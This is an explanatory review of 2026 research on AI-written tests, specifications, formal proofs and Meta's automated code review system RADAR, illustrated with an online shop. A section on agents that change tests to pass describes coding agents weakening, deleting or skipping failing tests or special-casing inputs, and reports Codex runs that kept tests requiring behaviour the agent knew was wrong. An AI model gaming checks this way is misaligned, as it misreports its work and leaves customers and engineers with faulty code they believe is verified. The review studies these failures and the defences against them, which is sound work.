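Writing the tests before the code keeps them from inheriting its faults. Charoosaei and colleagues cite work by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which tests generated from existing code did inherit its faults, which cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. Neither approach helps if the description doesn't say what should happen at exactly 100 units.

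A person can also check the expected outputs, as Charoosaei and colleagues recommend. This may take less skill than reviewing the code. The shop's marketing manager can't read Python, but she could look at a list of order sizes and prices and see that the price for 100 units is wrong.

### Agents' tests often match or beat human ones

Other studies from 2026 are much more favourable to AI. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) deleted the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and asked three coding agents to write new ones. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5, Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Cursor ran Grok 4.6. The researchers renamed parts of the code and removed most of its documentation to make it harder for the agents to recall the original tests. They then planted up to 120 mutants in each project.

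| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Original human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants detected | 82% | 78% | 72% | 63% |
| Lines covered | 93% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Edge cases covered | 89% | 84% | 72% | 46% |
| Vacuous tests | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Lines covered per test | 2.2 | 3.7 | 11.6 | 8.5 |

A test is vacuous if it still passes when the researchers replace the body of every function with a stub that does nothing. The edge-case figures are less reliable than the others because a language model both listed the edge cases and judged which ones the tests covered.

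All three agents' tests beat the human-written tests on the first three measures. Claude Code and Cursor achieved this partly by writing many small tests, which take longer to run and maintain. The agents' lead was also smaller on larger projects. On projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests detected about as many mutants as the human-written tests did. Many companies' codebases are far larger and more thoroughly tested than these projects, so the agents' lead there could be even smaller.

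Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, studied tests that an agent wrote during ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built a reverse-engineering tool over several weeks and written 1,423 tests for it, mostly without being asked. Leith compared a sample of these with human-written tests from pandas and Django. When he undid the code change that had come with each test, 96.6% of Claude's tests failed, as they should, compared with 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of those from pandas. Claude's tests also detected about as many mutants (copies of the code with small deliberate faults) as the human-written ones.

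This is good evidence that Claude's tests fail when somebody removes or breaks the behaviour they were written for. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour was right. If a change introduces a fault and its test expects the faulty behaviour, the test can also fail when the change is undone, and would then count as a success.

Leith also found tests that did not check what they were meant to check. One was supposed to show that the tool prefers an exact match over a partial one, but its data contained only one item, which both kinds of search would find. The test still passed after Leith removed the exact-match code. An AI-based review of the tests found critical flaws like this in 2.0% of Claude's tests, 1.5% of Django's and 0.3% of those from pandas, though these percentages come from only 12 tests in all.

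### What agents do on real projects

An agent that can write good tests when asked may not do so in everyday work. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,387 agent-written changes to Java and Python code and found that half included no changes to tests. Where agents did change tests, coverage of the lines they had written rose in only 36% of the Java changes and 22% of the Python ones. The existing Java tests often covered those lines already, whereas in Python agents usually added tests that didn't run the new lines. Error-handling code had the worst coverage, with tests missing more than 80% of its lines in both languages.

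People also skip tests, so these figures should be compared with human ones. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared changes made with and without agents, using 114,134 merged changes to 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, the odds that a change touched the tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. In the 95 projects they could build, they found no difference in how well tests covered the new code. Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with AI Agents*, likewise found that AI-written and human-written tests raised coverage by similar amounts. However, they could measure this in only three projects, and the average gains were a fraction of a percentage point.

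The content of the tests differs somewhat. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, used a program to scan about 205,000 test files without running them. Agents' files included nearly twice the variety of unusual inputs, such as zero or an empty list. They also had more signs of flakiness, meaning that a test may pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed.

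### Why both sets of results can be true

The favourable studies mostly measure whether tests would detect faults introduced later into working code, while the unfavourable ones measure whether tests detect faults the code already has. A model that copies expected outputs from the code can do well at the first task and badly at the second, because the copied outputs are reliable only when the code is correct.

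A test that enforces a fault can even raise the mutation score. In the faulty discount code, the condition is "more than 100 units". A mutation tool would probably try changing this to "100 or more", which is the correct rule. The test that expects no discount at 100 units fails on this corrected version, so the tool counts the mutant as detected and the score goes up.

This shouldn't happen often in the study by Pasternak and colleagues, because they chose projects whose code already passed its human-written tests. Nobody has that assurance about code an agent has just written. Leith adds that mutation scores are only a weak guide to how many real faults a test suite will find, and are more useful for ranking suites of the same size.

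Models write much better tests when they are told what the correct behaviour is. Leith cites a 2026 comparison on real Python bugs in which a model given the bug report and the fix wrote tests that detected 69% of the bugs, while the projects' existing tests detected 17%. The comparison favours the model, which was given information about each bug. But it does show that models can turn information about a fault into a working test, and that their main limitation is usually the lack of that information.

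Agent-written tests are therefore most useful to a team on old code that has worked for years, where they protect against later mistakes. If a new change passes the agent's own tests, that is weak evidence that the change is correct.

### Meta's catching tests

Meta has tried the opposite acceptance rule and looks for tests that fail. These "catching tests", described by Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, pass on the code before a change and fail on the code after it. Each test's expected output comes from the old code, so a fault in the new code can't affect that expected output.

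However, most changes are meant to alter what the program does, so a test that fails on the new version may have found only the intended difference. Meta's most successful method tries to avoid this by working out what the engineer meant to do. Suppose a checkout's bulk discount works correctly and an engineer's change adds voucher codes. A model reads the change with its title and summary and infers that the engineer wants to add vouchers and leave everything else alone. It then lists ways the change could go wrong, such as by accidentally altering the threshold for the bulk discount.

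For each of these risks, the model makes a mutant of the old code that contains the mistake, such as a version where the discount starts at 101 units. It writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant. In this example, the test would check that 100 units get 10% off. The system then runs the test on the engineer's change. If the test fails, the engineer may have made the same mistake as in the mutant, or another one with the same effect.

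Becker and colleagues compared five methods, which generated 22,126 tests in total. More than half the tests were by-products of an older system and almost never caught anything. The intent-based method produced 811 tests, of which 6.4% passed on the old code and failed on the new. This was more than twice the rate for a simpler method that looks for any difference between the two versions.

Most of these failures were still false alarms. Some occurred because the tests relied on details of the code that an engineer is free to change. Meta filters the failures with fixed rules for common mistakes and a panel of language models that judge whether the new behaviour looks unintended. In a trial on 600 failing tests, discarding those that the models scored lowest cut the work for human reviewers by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe that no real faults were missed as a result.

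People then chose which cases to raise with engineers. They described the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether the engineer expected it, without sending the test. Over about six weeks in autumn 2025, they contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in live systems.

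About one report in five was correct, even after the filters and the human selection. Meta could tolerate that because an engineer needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The share of serious faults was probably high largely because the system ran only on changes that Meta's risk model had flagged. Eight faults is a small number, and nobody knows how many the system missed.

Catching tests can miss faults in new features. When the shop first introduced its bulk discount, the old code gave no discount to anyone. The faulty new code wrongly gives none at 100 units, so any test at that quantity has the same result on both versions. A test at 101 units would fail on the new version, but only because the discount was working as intended. The method suits faults that damage existing behaviour, and a team needs another source of expected outputs for new behaviour.

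### Agents that change the tests to pass

When a correct test fails, a coding agent that can edit both the code and the tests has easier options than fixing the fault. If a shop's test expects 10% off at 100 units, the agent could weaken it to check only that the price is no higher than the full price. It could also delete the test, mark it to be skipped, or leave it alone and add a line of code that gives the discount only to the exact order the test uses. Each of these changes produces a passing result but leaves the shop's customers paying the wrong price.

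Pasternak and colleagues found something close to this when they read records of 675 test-writing runs by Codex. In 75 of them (11.1%), the agent kept a flawed oracle. In some of these runs, it recognised that the code's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required that behaviour. In others, it weakened a check until it no longer tested anything useful. They also cite a study by Bekmyradov, Pütz and Bartz-Beielstein on generated tests that end up empty so that they pass.

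The 11.1% combines several kinds of bad oracle, some of which may be honest mistakes, so it isn't a rate of deliberate cheating. It also comes from agents that were writing tests for code that mostly worked. An agent that has spent an hour failing to fix a bug is under more pressure to get a passing result without fixing it, and might do so more often.

Records of deleted tests are ambiguous too. Dipongkor and colleagues counted 82 deleted tests and 31 new ones among the Java changes where agents edited tests without improving incomplete coverage. Some of those deletions may have been right, because a test for a feature that no longer exists should go. Milanese and colleagues studied a much larger sample and found that changes made with an agent's help were less likely than human ones to delete or modify tests. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample contains only merged changes, so reviewers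 may already have turned away the worst cases. Records of deleted tests also wouldn't reveal special-casing, which leaves the tests unchanged.

A common way to make tampering harder is to run the tests from before the change, using a copy that the agent can't edit. The agent then can't pass by deleting or weakening those tests. Some changes legitimately require new expected outputs, so a person has to approve any edit to an existing test.

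Special-casing needs a different defence, because the code passes all the visible tests. A team can keep some tests where the agent can't read them, or run the code on new inputs each time. Code with a special line for one order of 100 units will then fail on a different order.

Mutation testing can expose a weakened test, which coverage figures miss because the test still runs the same lines. If the tests detect fewer mutants after a change than before, the change may have loosened a check. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that test generators report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. A coding agent's instructions could similarly let it stop and say that it can't make a test pass.

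Locking the tests causes problems if some of them enforce faults. If an agent correctly changes "more than 100" to "100 or more", the code will fail the old test for 100 units, and the agent can make it pass only by bringing the fault back. Somebody who knows the shop's rule has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

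## What can a check catch when the requirements are incomplete or written by AI?

Often the shop's rule is unwritten, and sometimes nobody has decided what it should be. A test or an AI reviewer can then check only whether the code, its comments and its tests agree with one another, because there is nothing outside the change to compare them with.

### How a guess passes every check

Suppose the marketing manager asks for each product page to show the average customer rating out of five, and for customers to be able to sort products by it. The request doesn't mention products that nobody has rated. For those, the function that calculates the average receives an empty list, and dividing by zero would crash the program. To prevent this, the coding agent makes the function return 0 for an empty list.

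It then writes a test that expects 4.5 for ratings of 4 and 5, and another that expects 0 for an empty list. Both pass. An AI reviewer approves the change because the code avoids the crash and a test covers the empty list. The manager wanted the page to show "No ratings yet" for new products, but each one appears with zero stars and drops to the bottom of the sorted list.

The test and the approval only repeat the agent's guess, so neither is evidence that the guess was right. An error message or the average for the whole shop would have passed just as easily with a matching test. To catch the zero, the reviewer would need to know what the manager wants. This is probably why most of the faults that Dong's reviewer missed lay outside the specification. A model can infer some missing intent, as Meta's does from a change's title and summary, but it can't infer a decision that nobody has made.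 The most useful thing a reviewer could do here is ask the manager what the code should show.

### The case for writing specifications first

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) hypothesizes that AI authors and AI reviewers make the same mistakes, which makes review circular when there is no specification. Zietsman argues that an executable specification, which a program can run as a test, removes this circularity. For the ratings, a scenario in the specification might require that when a customer opens the page of a product with no ratings, the page shows "No ratings yet". The agent's code would fail this scenario regardless of any model's assessment. Zietsman also hypothesizes that the faults such scenarios can't catch fall into a few known kinds, and that AI review should concentrate on some of those.

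The paper sorts faults into five categories and assigns checks to each. The examples here come from the shop.

| Kind of fault | Example | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has specified the case yet | A product without ratings | More scenarios |
| Too many cases to specify | Every mix of discount, voucher and delivery option | Tests with automatically varied inputs |
| Depends on the running system | Two customers buy the last item at once | Monitoring and load tests |
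| Structure of the code | Three copies of the discount rule | Tools that enforce design rules, then AI review |
| The specification is wrong | A scenario that counts delivery towards the £50 | Feedback from users |

Zietsman tested the claim that review without a specification is circular in three small experiments, each with five planted faults. Scenarios caught all 15. Claude caught every textbook mistake, which counts against the claim that such review is simply circular. The missed violations of industry rules support the claim better. One program broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. Four models reviewed it five times each, and every review missed the error. Another program swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude marked the swapped figures as correct in all five runs, while Gemini caught the error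 every time.

The scenarios' perfect score is weak evidence of their value, because whoever wrote them knew where the faults were. A team that writes scenarios before the code has to think of the unrated product without that knowledge, and thinking of it is most of the problem.

The experiments also don't include an AI reviewer that can read the specification, which is the most important comparison. The first run of one experiment came close by accident, because comments in the code stated the industry rules. Zietsman removed them after realising that the reviewer was comparing the code with the comments. Farrag's reviewers, who had a written requirement for every program, missed only about 1% of planted faults. So there is decent evidence that a check needs an outside statement of what the code is meant to do, but not that the check has to be a test.

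The division of labour in the table is less well supported. Zietsman assigns AI reviewers to judge structure, but acknowledges that no controlled study has isolated structural faults. The AI tools that Zhang and colleagues tested did poorly on maintainability and design, which are both matters of structure.

The content of a scenario must also come from outside the model, or the check is still circular. If the coding agent writes "then the page shows 0 stars", the shop has an executable specification but still has the same fault. Zietsman accepts this and leaves it to people to specify the intent.

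### Do agents ask when a request is incomplete?

The agent could have asked the manager about unrated products, but in early 2026 agents seldom asked the right questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with several necessary details missing, vague or contradictory. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied a detail only when asked about it specifically. When given all the details, models completed 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they completed 4% to 24%, mostly because they filled the gaps with confident assumptions.

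Models have improved a lot since then. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 10, GPT-6 Astra 65, Claude Fable 5.2 77 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, 80. These scores are probably higher than models would get in ordinary work, because the benchmark tells the agent to ask about anything it can't resolve, every task has something missing, and the colleague answers at once.

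Asking too much is also a problem, since a manager who gets fifty questions about a star rating will stop answering. ClarifyGPT, an older tool, has a model write several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. If one program returns 0 for an empty list and another reports an error, the request has a gap. *CONTRA* (2026) found that ClarifyGPT asked many unnecessary questions, while agents left to their own judgement often missed necessary ones. CONTRA's own method, which filters the questions, did better with all four agents tested. However, comparing programs can't reveal a gap that every program fills the same way, for example by returning 0 for an empty list.

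Missing details in the requirements cause failures that show up when the software is run. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found a large drop in correct code when requirements were ambiguous. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. An agent could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, then had to build the software alone. GPT-5.6 Luna passed the hidden acceptance tests on 6% of tasks without asking anything, 49% after asking, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The agents could run their own checks before submitting, but these evidently didn't reveal the missing requirements.

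The 6% probably overstates the harm. Some of the missing details were how to run the program and how to format its output, so an agent that guessed those wrong would fail the tests even if its software did roughly what the client wanted. Even after the client had fully explained initially hidden requirements, agents later gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of them, depending on the model. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions.

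### When the plan is wrong

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents with six models on 163 bug fixes and new features from real projects, and traced failures to the step where each first went wrong. In 46.7% of all runs, the work failed and the first mistake was a misunderstood requirement or a bad plan. For most combinations of agent and model, the largest cause was a requirement that the request had left implicit. For example, one request was about a program that removed spaces when it imported tab-separated files. It didn't mention that the program had to keep handling comma-separated files as before, so an agent could fix the tab-separated import and break the comma-separated one.

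A language model made these diagnoses, and people agreed with 46 of the 50 they checked. But it attributed each failure only to the earliest mistake, which exaggerates problems with requirements relative to problems with coding. The researchers also worked out the implicit requirements partly from the developers' fixes, so agents may have failed some tasks because of choices nobody could have inferred from the request.

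The agents' plans were better at identifying where to edit than how to check the result. Claude Code's plans covered about 80% of the reference points on location, but only 42% of those on constraints and validation. An engineer who approves such a plan may be approving a list of files to edit before the difficult decisions have been made.

Some teams try to prevent such failures by having an agent write a specification and then build from it. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), which advocates the practice, cites controlled studies with up to 50% fewer errors when people had refined the specifications. That condition often fails in practice. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed 266 active, popular repositories. Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most interviewees who used the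 tools without having built them read the drafts only in part or had other agents review them. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines of specifications. (Teams may discuss them elsewhere, so the true human share could be higher.)

Most of the people studied thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit found that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The team couldn't prove that the code was any better.

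Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues point out that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. In the ratings example, the specification would now contain the line "return 0 if there are no ratings", and an AI reviewer could correctly report that the code complies. Writing the guess down lets the manager read it and object, but if nobody reads it, it looks like an official requirement.

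### Turning requirements into tests

A team can avoid copying the code's mistakes into its tests by giving the test-writing model only the requirement. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with five models, most of them older, on ten real faults from a Java library. They wrote a plain-language requirement for each fault, and the models produced test oracles from it without seeing the code. Average accuracy, measured against the researchers' own oracle, ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. All five models handled a fault in calendar and time-zone behaviour but did poorly on one that involved counting digits to choose a number type.

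This was a favourable test because Ma and Eisty had derived the requirements from the developers' fixes, so the models only had to translate an intention that somebody had already worked out. An accurate oracle can also miss faults, since it can be right on most inputs and wrong on the one that exposes the fault. Hamidi and colleagues found much lower fault detection when models worked out expected outputs from task descriptions.

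### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Some checks don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In formal verification, the specification is a mathematical statement. A precondition defines which inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition defines what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code satisfies the postcondition for every permitted input. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues for this approach over testing, which covers only a finite number of inputs.

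Models are increasingly able to write code from a formal specification and prove that the code meets it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), they succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those figures are more than a year old.

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One theorem guarantees that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tried to break the library by running it more than 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it did find a crash in the part that opens archives, for which nobody had written a specification, and a memory fault in the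 runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

Few reviewers of any kind could match this record, but the guarantee covers only what the theorem states. A library whose compression and decompression functions both did nothing would satisfy the theorem above, even though every file would stay at its original size. The agents also proved other properties of lean-zip, such as facts about the compression format, but somebody has to think of asking for such proofs.

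The ratings function has the same weakness. An obvious postcondition, ignoring rounding, is

r × n = s

where r is the result, n the number of ratings and s their sum. For an empty list, n and s are both 0, so the equation becomes r × 0 = 0, which is true for any r. The verifier would accept a function that gives unrated products 0 stars, 5 stars or −17.

Gaps in specifications are common. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,910 small verified programs from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 (85%) had specifications that allowed more than one answer to the same input. One program should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 also passes. Allowing several answers isn't always a mistake. For example, a route planner may return any of several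 equally short routes.

An omission from a specification can be serious. Silva and colleagues describe how researchers disabled the part of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, that stopped it from processing the same request twice. The altered system still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection.

Making the specification stricter doesn't solve the problem if the added rule is wrong. If the agent wrongly adds that the result for an empty list must be 0, the specification allows only that answer, and the verifier will prove that the code returns it.

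Models that write formal specifications often get them wrong. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models formalise 581 programming-contest problems and tested the results on valid and invalid cases. The best model got 77.8% right and the other leading models 51% to 58%, even though contest problems state their rules far more fully than a marketing manager requesting software would. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. Faulty code makes the problem worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that when a verifier accepted a faulty program, it was more often because the model's specification required the faulty behaviour, as a fault-enforcing test does, than because the specification was too loose.

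Experts make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) identified a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of a cryptographic library. With that constant, decompressing zero gives a nonzero result. Symbolic Software is a competitor in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's maker, but a reader can check the arithmetic. The library's code was correct, but nobody noticed that it disagreed with the specification because the build settings skipped the proof that should have linked the two. Running that proof would have exposed the mismatch, and somebody would then have had to read the published standard to see which side was wrong.

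### What a person still has to decide

People with authority over the shop have to decide what customers see when a product has no ratings, which existing behaviour a change must preserve, and where the agent is free to choose. They also have to settle disagreements between code and specification. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues give an example in which a login session expires after 30 minutes in the specification but 60 in the code. A check can report the difference, but it can't show whether the agent ignored the specification or the team changed its mind and forgot to update the specification.

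They recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished software must meet, even when agents produce everything else. Most of their interviewees who did this, or who reviewed the agent's tests, didn't describe verification as a problem. This is only a loose association among a few volunteers, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

For the ratings, the manager could approve a short list of examples: ratings of 4 and 5 give 4.5 stars, a single 3 gives 3 stars, and no ratings give 0 stars. She would object to the last example at once. But she can't object to a case that isn't on the list, so the agent should start the list with the cases where it had to guess and mark them as guesses.

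## What happened when Meta let software approve changes without a human reviewer?

Many code changes don't require anyone to decide what the software should do. For example, deleting last year's discount function from the online shop's code shouldn't affect any customer if nothing uses it anymore. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now lets software review and merge some changes of this kind without a person involved. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), and reports that the changes RADAR handled caused far fewer incidents than other changes. Much of that difference probably comes from which changes RADAR accepts.

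### Why Meta built RADAR

Over one year, the number of significant lines in the average human-merged change at Meta rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code for colleagues to read. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell (they don't say by how much), and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

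Many of the new changes come from RACER, a Meta tool that hands routine work to a coding agent. Each kind of job, such as removing unused code or repairing a broken test, has a stored prompt called a runbook. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, and 59% of its merged changes had needed no human revision, so a colleague who reviews them will mostly be approving them.

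### From proposal to merge

RADAR first identifies the source of a change, because the source determines which checks apply.

| Source | What qualifies it | Risk limit | Does AI review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed transformation | People approve the program once | None | No |
| Program that uses a language model | Meta vets its configuration | Usually the safest 20% | Yes |
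| RACER runbook | A clean 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
| Person | Suitable role and on-call cover | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

A runbook has a clean record if its changes caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. It also needs enough merged changes for the record to be informative.

Fixed rules then stop RADAR from approving changes to open-source code, to code that falls under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (an American law on company accounts), or to anything that requires an additional review. For changes by people, the rules also exclude drafts, changes that somebody has already rejected, and changes that involve certain files or phrases. Runbooks with words such as "test" in their names are ineligible, so that RADAR doesn't alter the test infrastructure without human review.

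The next check is the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. RADAR ranks changes by this score. A limit of P20 admits only the lowest-scoring 20%, and P50 admits the lowest-scoring half.

An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts each edit into predefined categories. The safe ones include formatting, documentation, added tests, removal of unused code and restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged. The risky ones include logic errors, security holes, slow code and large structural changes. The reviewer approves a change only if it puts every edit in a safe category and rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is right when it gives a score of 8.

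These categories partly avoid the problem of missing specifications. A reviewer doesn't need to know the shop's discount policy to check that a function is no longer used. A change to the discount policy itself should go to a person, because the reviewer is also meant to refuse changes to business logic that need human judgement.

The last step is a set of deterministic checks, which give the same answer every time. Adams and colleagues describe them only briefly, but say that automated builds and tests must give an acceptable result. A bot's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author may merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards. If the change also passes stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review. The author can still ask for a human reviewer.

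Meta can pause the automation for any use that triggers a safety incident, and it permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook restrict how much damage a bad runbook can do before somebody notices.

Not every change goes through all these checks. Changes from fixed-transformation programs skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. One organisation within Meta set its risk limit for bots so loosely that it relies on the AI reviewer instead. The results combine all these routes, so they can't show how well any single check works.

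### What Meta reports

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. It reviewed about 25,000 on its busiest day. The revert rate was one third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

Adams and colleagues give only these ratios, not the underlying rates. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an older paper on the Diff Risk Score, gives a rough idea of scale. In one part of Meta in 2023, 305 of about 181,000 changes (0.17%) caused an incident. At that rate, 535,290 changes would cause about 900 incidents, and one fiftieth of that is about 18.

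The ratios may also be somewhat too favourable, because Adams and colleagues calculated them from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge. Some of those were probably never merged by anyone, so they couldn't have caused an incident. If every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be about half that of other changes, and the incident rate about 1/31 of theirs.

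Adams and colleagues report that the median time from publishing a change to closing it fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would be about 70%. The paper doesn't give the times in hours, so readers can't tell which is right. It also reports a 35% reduction in the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

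During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR later approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They conclude that safety did not suffer, but their evidence is the same pair of ratios for all 535,290 changes, with no separate figures for before and after. A rise in incidents after Meta relaxed the limit could therefore go unnoticed.

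### How safe would these changes have been anyway?

RADAR's changes should cause fewer incidents than others even if its AI reviewer does nothing, because Meta chooses them for being safe. This selection could explain some or all of the fiftyfold difference.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the Diff Risk Score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 1,000 changes cause 10 incidents. The 100 flagged changes would cause six, a rate of 6%, and the other 900 would cause four, a rate of 0.44%. The unflagged changes therefore have about one thirteenth of the flagged group's incident rate, entirely because the score sorted the changes by risk.

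RADAR's limits are stricter than this, letting through between 5% and 50% of changes instead of 90%. The best published measurement is for the 50% limit. In tests by Abreu and colleagues, the riskier half of changes contained 88.5% of those that caused incidents and the safer half contained 11.5%, so changes in the safer half were about one eighth as likely to cause an incident. Limits of 20% or 5% should produce a bigger gap, though Meta has not published figures for them.

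Going from one eighth to one fiftieth requires a further reduction by a factor of about six. RADAR's other rules could account for much of that reduction, since they exclude sensitive code and runbooks with a recent incident, and allow fixed transformations that people have already vetted. The risk score has probably improved too. In 2024 it caught 42.3% of incident-causing changes when it flagged 10% of all changes, compared with 60% in the newer illustration.

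A risk model alone may be able to produce the whole gap. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes one at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of changes have caused incidents. In a test on past changes, the model caught 78.8% of the risky ones, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If 5% of the test changes were risky, the changes it didn't flag caused incidents at about 1/84 the rate of those it did. That difference would be much smaller if a larger share of the test changes were risky.

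The AI reviewer also filters the changes, turning away any that don't fit a harmless category, whether or not they contain a fault. If a reviewer approved only spelling corrections in comments, those changes would rarely cause incidents, even if the reviewer never found a bug.

The difference between RADAR's two ratios supports the same conclusion. Meta trained the risk score to predict incidents, so selecting changes by that score should reduce incidents more than reverts, as it did. An AI reviewer that caught ordinary faults would probably reduce both. This evidence is only suggestive, because people also revert changes for reasons unrelated to faults, and a fault in unimportant code may lead to a revert without causing an incident.

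Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They did not assign changes to RADAR at random, the mix of eligible changes shifted during the rollout, and other updates may have coincided with the relaxed limit. When several changes merge close together, Meta may also blame the wrong one for an incident.

None of this means that RADAR is unsafe. If the changes it merges really cause so few incidents, for whatever reason, human review could not have prevented many. Domain experts at Meta also examined every RADAR incident, and none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would have missed them all. The experts made this judgement in retrospect, and the paper doesn't describe how they reached it, but it is the most direct evidence that dropping human review did little harm for these changes.

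Meta's decision to automate hardly depends on whether RADAR's good results came from the risk score or the AI reviewer. The difference is very important to a company that wants to copy RADAR with an AI reviewer but has no risk model trained on years of its own incidents. It would also matter to Meta if it extended RADAR to riskier changes, where the AI reviewer would have to find real faults.

### What the risk score did during code freezes

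Meta's earlier use of the risk score shows how well selecting risky changes can work without AI review. To avoid outages during busy periods such as the winter holidays, the company used to freeze parts of its codebase, restricting changes to files that experts had listed as dangerous. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) found that the experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of past changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. A statistical model that held back the same number would have caught 60.8%.

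Meta then used such a model in a winter freeze, and it held back 16% of changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's holiday period, but outages fell by 52%. Other improvements between the two years may account for some of the fall. Later versions of the score use a language model that reads the code. Meta (2025) reports that, during one sensitive event in 2024, it used the score and merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with minimal effects on live systems.

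Engineers at Meta normally review each other's changes, and the risk score decided only whether a change could merge during the freeze. RADAR uses similar scores to decide whether a person needs to look at the change. A model that ranks changes well can help with both decisions, but the scores are based mostly on human-reviewed changes. A low score therefore shows that a change is unlikely to cause an incident after human review, which is weaker evidence that it would be safe without it.

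### A trial of the AI reviewer

A randomised trial could separate the AI reviewer's effect from the effect of how the changes were selected. Meta would take changes that had passed the source, eligibility and risk checks but had not yet reached the AI reviewer, and randomly assign each one to review by a person, review by AI, or merging once the tests passed. Changes rejected in review would go back to their authors for repair.

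Comparing the AI group with the human group would show whether the replacement is safe for these changes, and comparing it with the unreviewed group would show what the AI reviewer adds. Meta should count incidents and reverts for every change assigned to a group, including those that a reviewer rejected, because otherwise a reviewer could improve its score by rejecting difficult changes.

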